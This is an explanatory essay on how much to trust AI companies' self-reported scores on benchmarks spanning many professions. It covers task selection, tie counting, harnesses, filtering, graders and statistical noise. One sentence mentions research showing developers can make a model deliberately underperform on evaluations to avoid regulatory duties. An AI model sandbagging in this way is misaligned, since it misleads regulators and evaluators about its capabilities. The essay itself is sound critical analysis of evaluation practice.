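# How far to trust AI developers' own scores on evaluations that span many fields

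## What these evaluations are and how their results reach the public

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Every model faces the same tasks, so people can compare one with another. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes in its definition that people take the tasks to represent something wider, such as legal work or reasoning. For example, people care about a model's answer to one question on contract law mainly because it suggests how the model would answer other contract questions.

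A benchmark is broad when its tasks come from many unrelated professions or academic subjects. A benchmark of ten thousand programming problems is large but narrow. Broad evaluations are useful to companies that build AI models because their products are general-purpose, and a single score covering dozens of fields is a quick way to argue that a product will help any reader. Most of the scores the public sees are self-reported, meaning that the company that built the model also published the score.

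### From exams to pieces of work

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Experts then wrote harder questions. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions designed so that non-experts would fail even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, is meant to test the edge of academic knowledge. Both are narrower than their reputations suggest. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology.

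Some of these exams have also become too easy for the best models. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) called GPQA saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, supports this. All six models in its table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond.

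Benchmark developers have turned to whole pieces of professional work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, in which models produce things like legal briefs and nursing care plans for 44 occupations. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, cover 55 subfields with long computer-based tasks that experts supplied from their own past projects. They argue that AI systems had passed one celebrated test after another without much visible effect on most professions, and they largely blame the tests. They may overstate the tests' role. When OpenAI launched GDPval, it pointed out that the internet and smartphones each took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread adoption. Slow adoption would produce the same gap between test results and effects on professions even if the tests were perfect. But the complaint still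 has force, because most paid work, unlike an exam question, doesn't come with everything needed to complete it.

### What stands behind "72% across 40 professions"

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 72% on a benchmark covering 40 professions. The figure is invented but realistic. Suppose also that the benchmark has 200 tasks, five per profession, and that a human expert has done each one too.

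Somebody chose those 40 professions and 200 tasks, and somebody also decided which tasks counted toward the scores. Readers can easily miss the second decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI also noted that the Fable result left out nine tasks that a fallback model had handled. The two scores therefore covered slightly different sets of tasks. Whether this matters to the 5.5-point lead depends on how many tasks there were and how Fable would have done on the nine left out.

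One product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. In a note at the bottom, OpenAI says it ran its benchmarks in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from that of the ChatGPT people use.

The company also picked an effort level, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends before it answers. More effort usually costs more and takes longer, so a customer may well run the model at a lower level than the company did. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on professional tasks at the highest level that ChatGPT Pro offered. For GPT-6 Astra it published "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings. This is a legitimate measure of how well the model can perform, but a buyer may want to know how well it will perform at the setting they use.

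The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and collects its answers. It can be a few lines of code or an elaborate system with its own memory, and the choice can change a score enormously. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, by surrounding Claude Opus 5 with sophisticated memory and tools, while the model's baseline was roughly 30%. For this reason Sun and colleagues score the harness and the model together, and a claim such as "the model scored 72%" is strictly about both.

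Next comes the grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model. For exam questions the grader checks answers against an answer key, the stored correct answers or marking criteria. For a sales presentation there is no single correct answer, so GDPval's graders are professionals from the relevant occupation, who compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which and call it better, as good, or worse. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work, and here a small decision about ties does a great deal. Suppose that in the invented case the graders preferred the model 102 times, preferred the human 56 times and called 42 comparisons a tie:

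| How the company counts ties | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As successes for the model | (102 + 42) / 200 | 72% |
| As half a success | (102 + 21) / 200 | 61.5% |
| Not as successes | 102 / 200 | 51% |

All three are honest summaries of the same 200 judgements, as long as the company states which one it used. In the real case, OpenAI likewise made clear in its announcement that the 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts both wins and ties. It gave the share of clear wins, 49.8%, in the appendix.

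An average also hides differences between professions. A model that scores 95% in 20 professions and 49% in the other 20 averages 72%, and so does a model that scores 72% in every one. An accountant therefore learns very little from the average about how well a model does accounting. The average is also less exact than it looks, because the 200 tasks are only a sample of those the company might have used. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited similar measurements would give, is about √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, assuming the tasks are independent. If a rival scored 75%, luck in the choice of tasks could explain its three-point lead.

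Last, the company decided to publish the score. It may have run six broad evaluations and published the one that came out best. Choosing which results to publish after seeing them is selective reporting, and a reader who sees only the published figure has almost no way to detect it. TechRepublic noticed that GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, was missing from the launch of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was presenting the model as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI may have had a mundane reason for leaving it out, but outsiders can't tell whether the reason was mundane or embarrassing.

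### How the figure reaches its readers

Scientific results traditionally appear in a journal or at a conference after other researchers have reviewed them. Baack and colleagues find that, for AI models, this route has largely been replaced by the release announcement, the blog post or press release that launches a model. A longer technical document, the system card, often accompanies the announcement, but the announcement is what most people read. It promotes the model as well as reporting measurements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the line "A new standard for professional work", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of achievements and then gives the price.

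The speed of model releases probably explains much of the change. According to Baack and colleagues, the main AI conferences take five to six months to publish a paper after it is submitted. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks, so a reviewed paper on the older model's scores would have appeared after its successor. Peer review now tends to cover the benchmark rather than the score. For example, *Nature* published the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, but OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% on that benchmark in an announcement, without peer review.

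News reports do not fill the gap, at least on the first day. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* on the technology site VentureBeat, describes a closed press briefing for GPT-6 Astra and launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance. For Anthropic's November release, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "nothing short of impressive" less than an hour after the announcement, too soon for anyone to have rerun a broad evaluation. Fortune (2025) was more careful with GPT-5.2's professional-work result, attributing it to data that OpenAI had released, so readers at least know whose number it is.

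Independent scores, from bodies that did not build the model, sometimes come out as quickly as the developer's own. On the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind Claude Fable 5.2 on its own combined index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI reported a higher score for it than for Fable on Agents' Last Exam. Both results can be correct because the two evaluations contain different tasks, but which company seemed to be leading would have depended on which result a reader saw.

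The people who act on these scores have money at stake. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use coding scores to promote new models and that other firms use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. Broad evaluations serve the same purpose for office work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* treats the model's launch, including its GDPval score, as a return-on-investment case aimed at business customers. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives recite their MMLU results to shareholders.

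A good score can bring customers, capital and attention, and companies spend accordingly. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. Competition adds to the pressure. GPT-5.2 appeared less than a month after GPT-5.1, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" after Google released a strong model, though another OpenAI executive denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response. Benchmark results have also affected funding for AI as a whole. According to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, a poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped reduce funding for decades, and an outstanding result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, revived it in 2012.

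The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so a very high score could in principle bring extra duties and give developers a reason to want lower scores. Eriksson and colleagues mention research showing that developers can program a model to underperform. In a release announcement, though, nearly all the incentives favor high scores.

These incentives give readers a reason to ask which choices behind a score could have been made differently and who made them, but they don't show that any given score is false. Companies do publish results in which a competitor's model scores higher. When OpenAI launched GDPval, the best model in its comparison was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, the new model is behind three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam.

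### Getting the same number, and knowing what it means

People who distrust a benchmark score often have two separate worries. The first is whether someone else would get the same number. A replication is an independent attempt to obtain a reported result again, with the same tasks or new ones of the same kind. Whether it can succeed depends on factors such as the harness, the effort level and the grader. The second worry is whether the number means what people say it means. Researchers call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, advises benchmark makers to define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify their claim to have done so.

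A score can be reproducible without measuring what a developer says it measures. GPQA Diamond's questions are multiple-choice, so a competent outsider using the same model and settings should get close to the published figure. But a company that cites this figure as evidence of general knowledge is relying on a test that is 90% chemistry and physics and has no questions on history or law.

Professional benchmarks come closer to what people care about, but they have a subtler form of the same problem. If a second team of graders reproduced GPT-5.2's 70.9% exactly, that would support OpenAI's statement about "well-specified knowledge work tasks", since clear wins outnumbered losses by 49.8% to 29.1%. It would not show that the model could do 44 jobs. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of GDPval that the tasks are one-shot, with no client feedback or second draft, and that most jobs are more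 than a collection of tasks that can be written down. People who repeat the score tend to leave out both these limitations and OpenAI's careful wording.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that adding more fields to a benchmark cannot make it a measure of general ability. They compare a finite benchmark to a museum in a children's story, which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits because it claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold oddly chosen samples, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The argument seems right when a score is said to measure general ability. It has less force against a modest claim about 40 named professions, where one can at least ask whether the tasks are typical of the work.

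Hardt is more sympathetic to benchmarks. He reports that when ImageNet dominated the field, researchers found that the ranking of models carried over from one set of images to another, but absolute scores did not, even between similar sets. So in a result like "72% across 40 professions", the 72% may deserve the least confidence, since the model's rank among its rivals might hold on different tasks when the percentage would not. But Hardt also reports that rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many different tasks, as broad evaluations do, and that adding a weak model to the comparison can then change the order of the leaders.

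Hardt also warns that models may differ in how well they have been prepared for a test. Today's models train on vast amounts of internet text, and outsiders seldom know whether that text included the test questions or something close to them. Exposure to such material, in training or during the test itself, is called contamination. Hardt compares it to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam and beats a stronger one who has not. Repeating the exam with the same questions would not reveal the cramming, because the student would get the same mark again.

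## Choosing the fields and collecting the tasks

Anyone who builds a broad evaluation has to decide what its tasks are a sample of. A pollster predicting an election samples likely voters, but professional work has no such obvious boundary. It could mean the jobs that employ the most people, every job that can be done at a computer, or only the jobs where companies will soon pay for AI. A model would probably score differently on each, so a figure like "72% across 40 professions" depends partly on which definition the evaluation's builders chose.

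### Four ways to choose the fields

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, the researchers picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more important and frequent tasks counting for more. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

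Agents' Last Exam also relies on O*NET but ignores economic size. Sun and colleagues had a small AI model screen all 1,016 of the database's occupation entries for jobs whose main products can be made at a computer and checked objectively. They grouped the 117 remaining occupation codes into 51 subfields by kind of work, added four for newer digital work that the official classification doesn't list yet, and sorted all 55 into 13 industry clusters. By their count, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 subfields and MMLU covers 26. But they defined the subfields themselves, so their own benchmark was bound to cover all 55.

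The third approach is to choose fields by predicting where the money will be. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, launched GDPx in November 2026 with 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). The firm deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

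Humanity's Last Exam is made up of difficult academic questions that experts sent in and its organisers then tested on the leading models of the time. They kept a question with an exact answer only if every model got it wrong. They allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Reviewers then cut the remaining questions down to 2,500. The resulting exam doesn't represent any body of work. Nobody tried to balance the subjects, which probably helps explain why so much of it is mathematics.

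### Is GDP a good guide?

In *GDPx*, the article introducing SemiAnalysis's benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or the official list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models earn back their cost, rather than evenly from across the economy. If they are right, a benchmark that devotes many of its tasks to real estate measures little of the progress that matters most commercially.

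GDP is an odd guide to work. For example, US statisticians count the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes as output of the real estate sector, although no employee produces it. GDPval reduces this problem by using wages to choose occupations within a sector, but it still uses GDP to choose the sectors. GDP has no influence after that, so a sector that contributes 5.1% of GDP can supply as many occupations as one twice its size. A sector that contributes 4.9% supplies none. A GDPval score therefore doesn't represent the US economy in the way that a properly weighted poll represents an electorate.

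Still, GDPval's rule has two advantages. Anyone with the same public statistics can check it, and a developer can't easily bend it toward fields where its own model does well. SemiAnalysis's list rests on a forecast, and GDPx can't test that forecast because it contains only the fields the forecast favors. If models became excellent at insurance work, GDPx scores might not change. Four of GDPx's 11 fields (chip design, software engineering, alignment and recursive self-improvement) are also largely the AI industry's own work, and people outside the industry might choose different fields as the most valuable.

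The better approach depends on the question. An investor who wants to know which model leads in chip design should prefer GDPx, while GDPval, despite its crude cut-offs, is better for a labor ministry wondering how many office jobs AI might change. A company that advertises a score "across professions" is making a claim about the ministry's kind of question, so it needs a sample not chosen for its commercial promise.

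### From a piece of work to a test task

Once the builders have their list, they need tasks. For example, an accountant might want to contribute to GDPval a quarterly reconciliation she once prepared for a client. She needs at least four years of experience, though the average contributor had 14, and she has to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. She then writes a request like one a client might send, attaches the files needed to carry it out, and supplies a finished spreadsheet for graders to compare with a model's.

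She also matches her request to the tasks that O*NET lists for accountants, so the organisers can see whether contributors are covering the whole occupation or repeating one kind of task, such as reconciliations. An AI model screens her submission, then people review it at least three times, and five times on average. She revises the task between rounds. Experts in the occupation rate how difficult and how typical it is, and estimate how long it takes. The organisers multiply that time by the occupation's median hourly wage to put a dollar value on the task. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

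The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, after removing details that could identify the contributors. Patwardhan and colleagues also got their headline results from those 220 tasks. A company can therefore truthfully say that GDPval contains 1,320 tasks and report its model's GDPval score without mentioning that the score comes from a sixth of them.

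Tasks for Agents' Last Exam also start from experts' past projects, but they need more engineering. Reviewers accept a proposal or send it back. Engineers then build a virtual computer with the right software and write a program to check the result, and a committee of experts inspects the finished task. In one task, a model has to simulate molten plastic filling a mold and report figures such as pressure and clamping force to within 1% of a hidden reference. Sun and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but scored 0.476 out of 1 after submitting some estimates instead of the simulation's results.

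The October 2026 version of the benchmark contains 1,490 tasks, 323 of which had not yet gone through quality control. The total slightly overstates the benchmark's breadth, because one piece of work can produce several tasks. One machining job accounts for 18, each with a different metal part, and we learn less about a model from these than we would from 18 unrelated jobs.

### Work that the tasks leave out

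None of these benchmarks tests physical work. Roofing is left out entirely, but the gap is harder to notice in occupations that are included. GDPval includes an occupation if at least 60% of its weighted work is digital, so up to 40% of that work may go untested. A score for nurses, for example, covers only the documents they produce.

Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Agents' Last Exam covers some of this work, since its models have to operate professional programs such as the video editor DaVinci Resolve. But it leaves out much open-ended work, because a computer program usually has to be able to check the result. Its builders would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, but accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can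 compare the maps and characters with the original. Many jobs consist largely of open-ended requests. GDPval can include more of them because people judge the results.

Confidential work is probably scarce in both benchmarks. A lawyer's hardest merger may be exactly the file that they can't give to a benchmark.

The tasks also leave out teamwork and the job of figuring out what needs to be done. Reviewers rightly remove ambiguity and add missing information, because nobody can grade a vague task fairly. But real instructions are often vague, and a good employee notices what is missing and asks. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell.

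The scores probably exaggerate how useful the models are in most respects. But one-shot tasks make the models look less useful, because in an office a model could often ask a question or fix a mistake over several rounds of comments.

### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark builders have good reason to want hard tasks, because a task that every leading model passes costs money to run and doesn't help distinguish between them. GDPx's builders aim for tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and Humanity's Last Exam used an even stricter filter.

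But a filter like this lowers some models' scores more than others'. Suppose that a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and that two equally good models, A and B, can each solve 600 of them, with 480 in common. The builder tests the candidates on model A and keeps the 400 that A fails. Model B can solve 120 of those, so on the finished benchmark B scores 30% and A scores zero. If A's successor has similar weaknesses, it will be at a disadvantage too. Testing on several companies' models spreads the disadvantage among them, but still favors any model that wasn't tested. Discarding only the tasks that every tested model passes would be safer, because it removes the same number of successes from each.

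Filtering also distorts comparisons over time. Models' answers vary between runs, so a model will fail some tasks during filtering that it could solve on another run. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, and the builder removes the tasks it solves on the first run, it will still solve about 20% of the remaining tasks on the second. Its score on those tasks rises from zero to 20% even though the model hasn't improved. GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is far too high to be explained by this kind of luck, so there has been real progress since the exam appeared. But filtering was partly responsible for the first models' very low scores, so a chart that starts with them exaggerates the improvement.

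Filtering also changes what the score measures. The best model on GDPx scored 12% on tasks that people picked because models like it usually fail them, so the score does not mean that it can do 12% of the valuable work in those 11 fields. Kan and colleagues argue that builders need real expertise to make tasks hard for the right reasons. They are right, because a filter that keeps whatever models fail also keeps questions with wrong stored answers. Even with experts, builders can make tasks too hard. Nearly every model scored zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks, so those two fields barely help to rank the models.

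### Why the hardest tier got harder

Agents' Last Exam shows how much these choices can matter. Its builders divide the public tasks into three tiers, partly so that people with small budgets can run only some of them, since one attempt at a task typically costs $3 to $10. The table gives the share of tasks in each tier on which agents earned full marks in the June 2026 version. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses made by OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively. The last column averages the 25 pairings of model and harness that Sun and colleagues tested in full.

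| Tier | Contents | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | Tasks that current agents can partly complete | 59 | 42.4% | 23.7% | 24.8% |
| Full-Spectrum | One task from each subfield | 55 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 11.9% |
| Last-Exam | Tasks that most agents fail completely | 35 | 8.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

Requiring full marks is a strict standard. When partial credit is counted, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 70.7 out of 100 on the Near-Term tasks and 13.8 on the Last-Exam tasks.

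In the October version, Sun and colleagues report an average below 1% for the hardest tier, down from 2.6% in June. A fall is surprising because models improved between the two versions, but it amounts to little more than half a task per pairing. The June tier had 35 tasks, so an average of 2.6% is slightly less than one task per pairing. The October tier has 38 tasks, so an average below 1% is fewer than 0.4 tasks per pairing.

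The most likely cause is a change in which tasks belong to the Last-Exam tier. Between the two versions, the Near-Term tier grew from 59 tasks to 67 and the Last-Exam tier from 35 to 38. The Last-Exam tier consists of tasks that most agents fail, so moving out a few that some agents had passed would lower its average even if no model got worse. The overall results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5, running in the OpenClaw harness, passed 34 of 149 tasks in June and 21.1% in October, or about 34 of 160. Weak new models are a poor explanation, because the models added for October included Claude Fable 5, which scored about as well as the better June models. However, stricter checks on two or three tasks could also have lowered the average, and the published counts don't rule that out.

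In either case, "below 1%" is weak evidence about how far AI is from doing difficult professional work. The builders chose the tier's tasks because agents fail them, so we should expect a figure near zero.

The public task list has kept changing. OpenAI featured the benchmark when it released GPT-5.6 in July, and *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the university center behind the benchmark, gave that model a pass rate of 30.6% on 152 tasks. A later leaderboard from Sun and colleagues used 147 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. The next list, in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, has 122 tasks. On that list, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a gap of less than one point, down from four.

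The shorter list can't be the whole reason. Astra's scores amount to about 50 passes on the longer list and 52 on the shorter one, and removing tasks can't add passes. Its total running time also fell from 146 hours to 80, which suggests that somebody ran it again. A reader comparing the July figure with a v1.1 figure would be comparing different models on different tasks, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the models.

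Even within one version, the choice of subset affects scores. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on both the public tasks and the full pool, it did better on the full pool, because the public set contains all of the hardest tier. Its results by industry on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89, so the public tasks are a decent guide to a model's relative strengths, although they understate its pass rate on the whole collection.

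### How little a few tasks can say about one field

With a fixed budget, covering more fields means fewer tasks in each. The next table shows how this affects the result for a single field. It assumes that the model would pass exactly half of all the tasks the field could supply, and that each task gives one pass-or-fail result.

| Set of tasks | Tasks | Fields | Average tasks per field | Standard error for one field |
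|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 44 | 30 | 9 points |
| GDPx | 206 | 11 | 19 | 12 points |
| GDPval, public set | 220 | 44 | 5 | 22 points |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | 55 | 2 | 34 points |

If each profession has only five tasks, a model that passes three accounting tasks and four legal ones scores 20 points higher in law because of a single task. Patwardhan and colleagues reduce some of the noise by running each model three times on every task and having three people grade each result. These nine comparisons per task help with the model's inconsistency and disagreement among graders, but with only five tasks, the selection may still happen to suit the model.

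More tasks per field don't remove every problem either. According to the benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, 14 data companies supplied the tasks, and nine of the 11 fields have only one supplier. A model's result in biology therefore depends on one company's idea of biology, and if that company likes a certain kind of problem, more of its tasks would repeat the bias.

Builders can merge related fields to get larger groups. Sun and colleagues do this to compare industries. They find that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both score around 60% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 30% in visual media and in education. They leave out transportation because it has so few tasks. Merging makes the scores steadier but less specific, so the score for a film editor's field also covers animators.

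The other option is to cover fewer professions. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers only the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. People from those professions wrote the tasks, which require a model to work through files and several applications. The best of the eight agents tested, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of the tasks. A bank can learn more from that figure than from an average across 44 occupations, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from it.

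## Grading the answers and checking the answer key

Answers in a broad evaluation take very different forms. A physics question may need one number, an accounting task a spreadsheet, and a nursing task a care plan. Benchmark builders mainly use four grading methods: matching a short answer to the key, checking a file with a program, marking work against a rubric, and judging which of two pieces of work is better. The cheaper methods suit only tasks with a clear right answer, which is why Agents' Last Exam leaves out so much open-ended work.

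### What each method costs and misses

Matching costs almost nothing per answer, because a short program can compare thousands of answers with the key. But it doesn't check how the model reached its answer, and it can mark a right answer wrong if the form is unexpected. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Some questions ask which hacking group was behind an attack, and one group may have several names, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. The benchmarks have different rules for these aliases, and scores under those rules differed by up to 70 percentage points. On another benchmark, one model scored 0.3% when its output had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with the right answer.

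One remedy is to have an AI model decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, describes an "equality checker" of this kind. The checker can handle aliases and different ways of writing a formula, but its mistakes also affect the score.

A program can also check whole files, for example by recalculating a spreadsheet's totals or running the software that a model has written. Running a check takes little effort, but somebody has to write a separate one for nearly every task, and it covers only what its writer thought of. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fails a correct solution because the solution's output doesn't end with a line break. Other checks are too loose and pass work that is obviously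 wrong. Simple programs also can't assess whether a report is clear enough to send to a client.

Rubrics suit more open-ended work. A rubric for a memo about buying a company might give points for noticing that the largest customer can cancel its contract after a sale. An expert writes the criteria once, and then a person or an AI model can mark any number of memos. The marks show which parts of the job the tested model got wrong. However, a memo can get most of the points and still contain an error that would ruin the deal, if the expert didn't think to penalise it. Graders may also disagree about whether a memo deserves a 3 or a 4 on broad criteria such as "well argued".

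Asking graders which of two pieces of work is better avoids having to define what a score of 4 means. This method suits almost any kind of work, but it usually takes the most labor when people do the grading, and the result is only relative. A model's report can beat a careless one without being good enough to use, or lose to an excellent one and still be usable. A win rate also counts a slightly dull slide deck and a dangerous medical error as one loss each. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate GPT-5's work on GDPval tasks it had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

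### How OpenAI graded GDPval

In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a human contributor's file without knowing which is which, so they need no answer key. The human's file serves much the same purpose as a key, and a poor file makes it easier for every model to win.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model takes nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 in total, which is roughly a working year of one person's time. That workload is a reason to use an AI grader, as Artificial Analysis does in its own version of GDPval.

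The comparisons may not have been fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, and they admit that experts may have guessed which model wrote an answer. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who dislikes AI writing could have marked down answers with these signs, and one who admires a particular model could have favored its answers.

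OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. Two experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time on average, and the grader agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, according to the paper's appendix.

Neither figure is a simple count of matching verdicts. A verdict is worth 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. (In OpenAI's headline scores a tie counts as a full success, so the same verdict can be worth half a point in one calculation and a whole point in another.)

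By this formula, graders who chose win, tie and loss at random and equally often would have an average agreement of 5/9, or about 56%. The experts are 15 points above that level and the automated grader is 10 points above it. The five-point gap between them, which OpenAI describes as only 5%, is a third of the distance between the experts and random guessing.

The true baseline for agreement between graders depends on how often a model wins. When a model is weak, nearly everyone prefers the human's work, so even careless graders usually agree. Patwardhan and colleagues found the most agreement on the weaker models. The averages therefore probably overstate how well graders agree about the best models, the ones companies compare in their announcements.

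### What 71% agreement means for a small gap

Two accountants can prefer different spreadsheets for good reasons, so disagreement between graders doesn't mean that 29% of GDPval's verdicts are wrong. Random disagreements also partly cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, so a gap of a few points between two models can still be meaningful.

Random grading errors push every score toward 50%. Suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the worse piece of work 18% of the time. Two such graders will agree on about 70% of comparisons. If model A's work is really better than the human's on 70% of tasks, its expected score is 0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18, or 62.8%. If model B's is really better on 60%, its expected score is 56.4%. The real gap of ten points shrinks to about six, which luck in the choice of tasks can more easily hide.

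Graders' shared tastes are a worse problem because they can create a gap between models' scores. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A panel of experts who cared a lot about layout would favor Claude, and hiring more experts with the same taste would make the result more precise without removing the bias. So when two models are three points apart, we can't tell from the 71% figure alone whether the gap is real. We would also want to know whether the same people graded both models and why they preferred the winner.

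The automated grader may be biased. It agreed with the experts less when it assessed strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that AI models often favor their own answers. It is therefore a poor choice for deciding a close comparison between OpenAI and a competitor. OpenAI recommends using human experts and calls the automated grader experimental.

The automated grader also can't handle every task. It has no internet access, runs only one programming language and works poorly with sounds other than speech, so Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. Three of the 12 are software development tasks. The public set has only five tasks for each occupation, so an automated score for software developers rests on two.

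### How many AI graders are enough

AI graders are cheap enough that a company can use several. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tried to work out how many it needs. Nine AI graders gave marks from 0 to 5 to answers from 42 systems, which were 14 models with three sets of instructions each. The answers came from three established benchmarks of chatbot-style requests, and a fourth set that Anand built by choosing requests on which the systems differed. With every grader marking every system's answers three times, Anand could separate several sources of error. For T tasks, G graders and R repeated markings, the error in comparing systems has the variance

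a/T + b/G + c/(T × G) + e/(T × G × R)

Here *a* measures how much the systems' relative performance changes from task to task, and *b* measures how much graders differ in which systems they favor. The term *c* covers disagreements about a particular system on a particular task, and *e* covers random changes when the same grader marks the same answer again.

The term *b* is not divided by T. A grader that favors one model's style will do so however many tasks the benchmark contains. If a company uses a single grader, adding tasks can almost eliminate every other source of error but will not reduce *b*.

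Anand measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems, once this error is included. The table shows how many graders it took to reach 0.8, a common standard, with 30 tasks and three markings of each answer.

| Source of the tasks | Using six current AI graders | Using all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1 | 2 |
| Anand's own selection | 1 | 2 |
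| AlpacaEval 2 | 3 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 5 | 25 |

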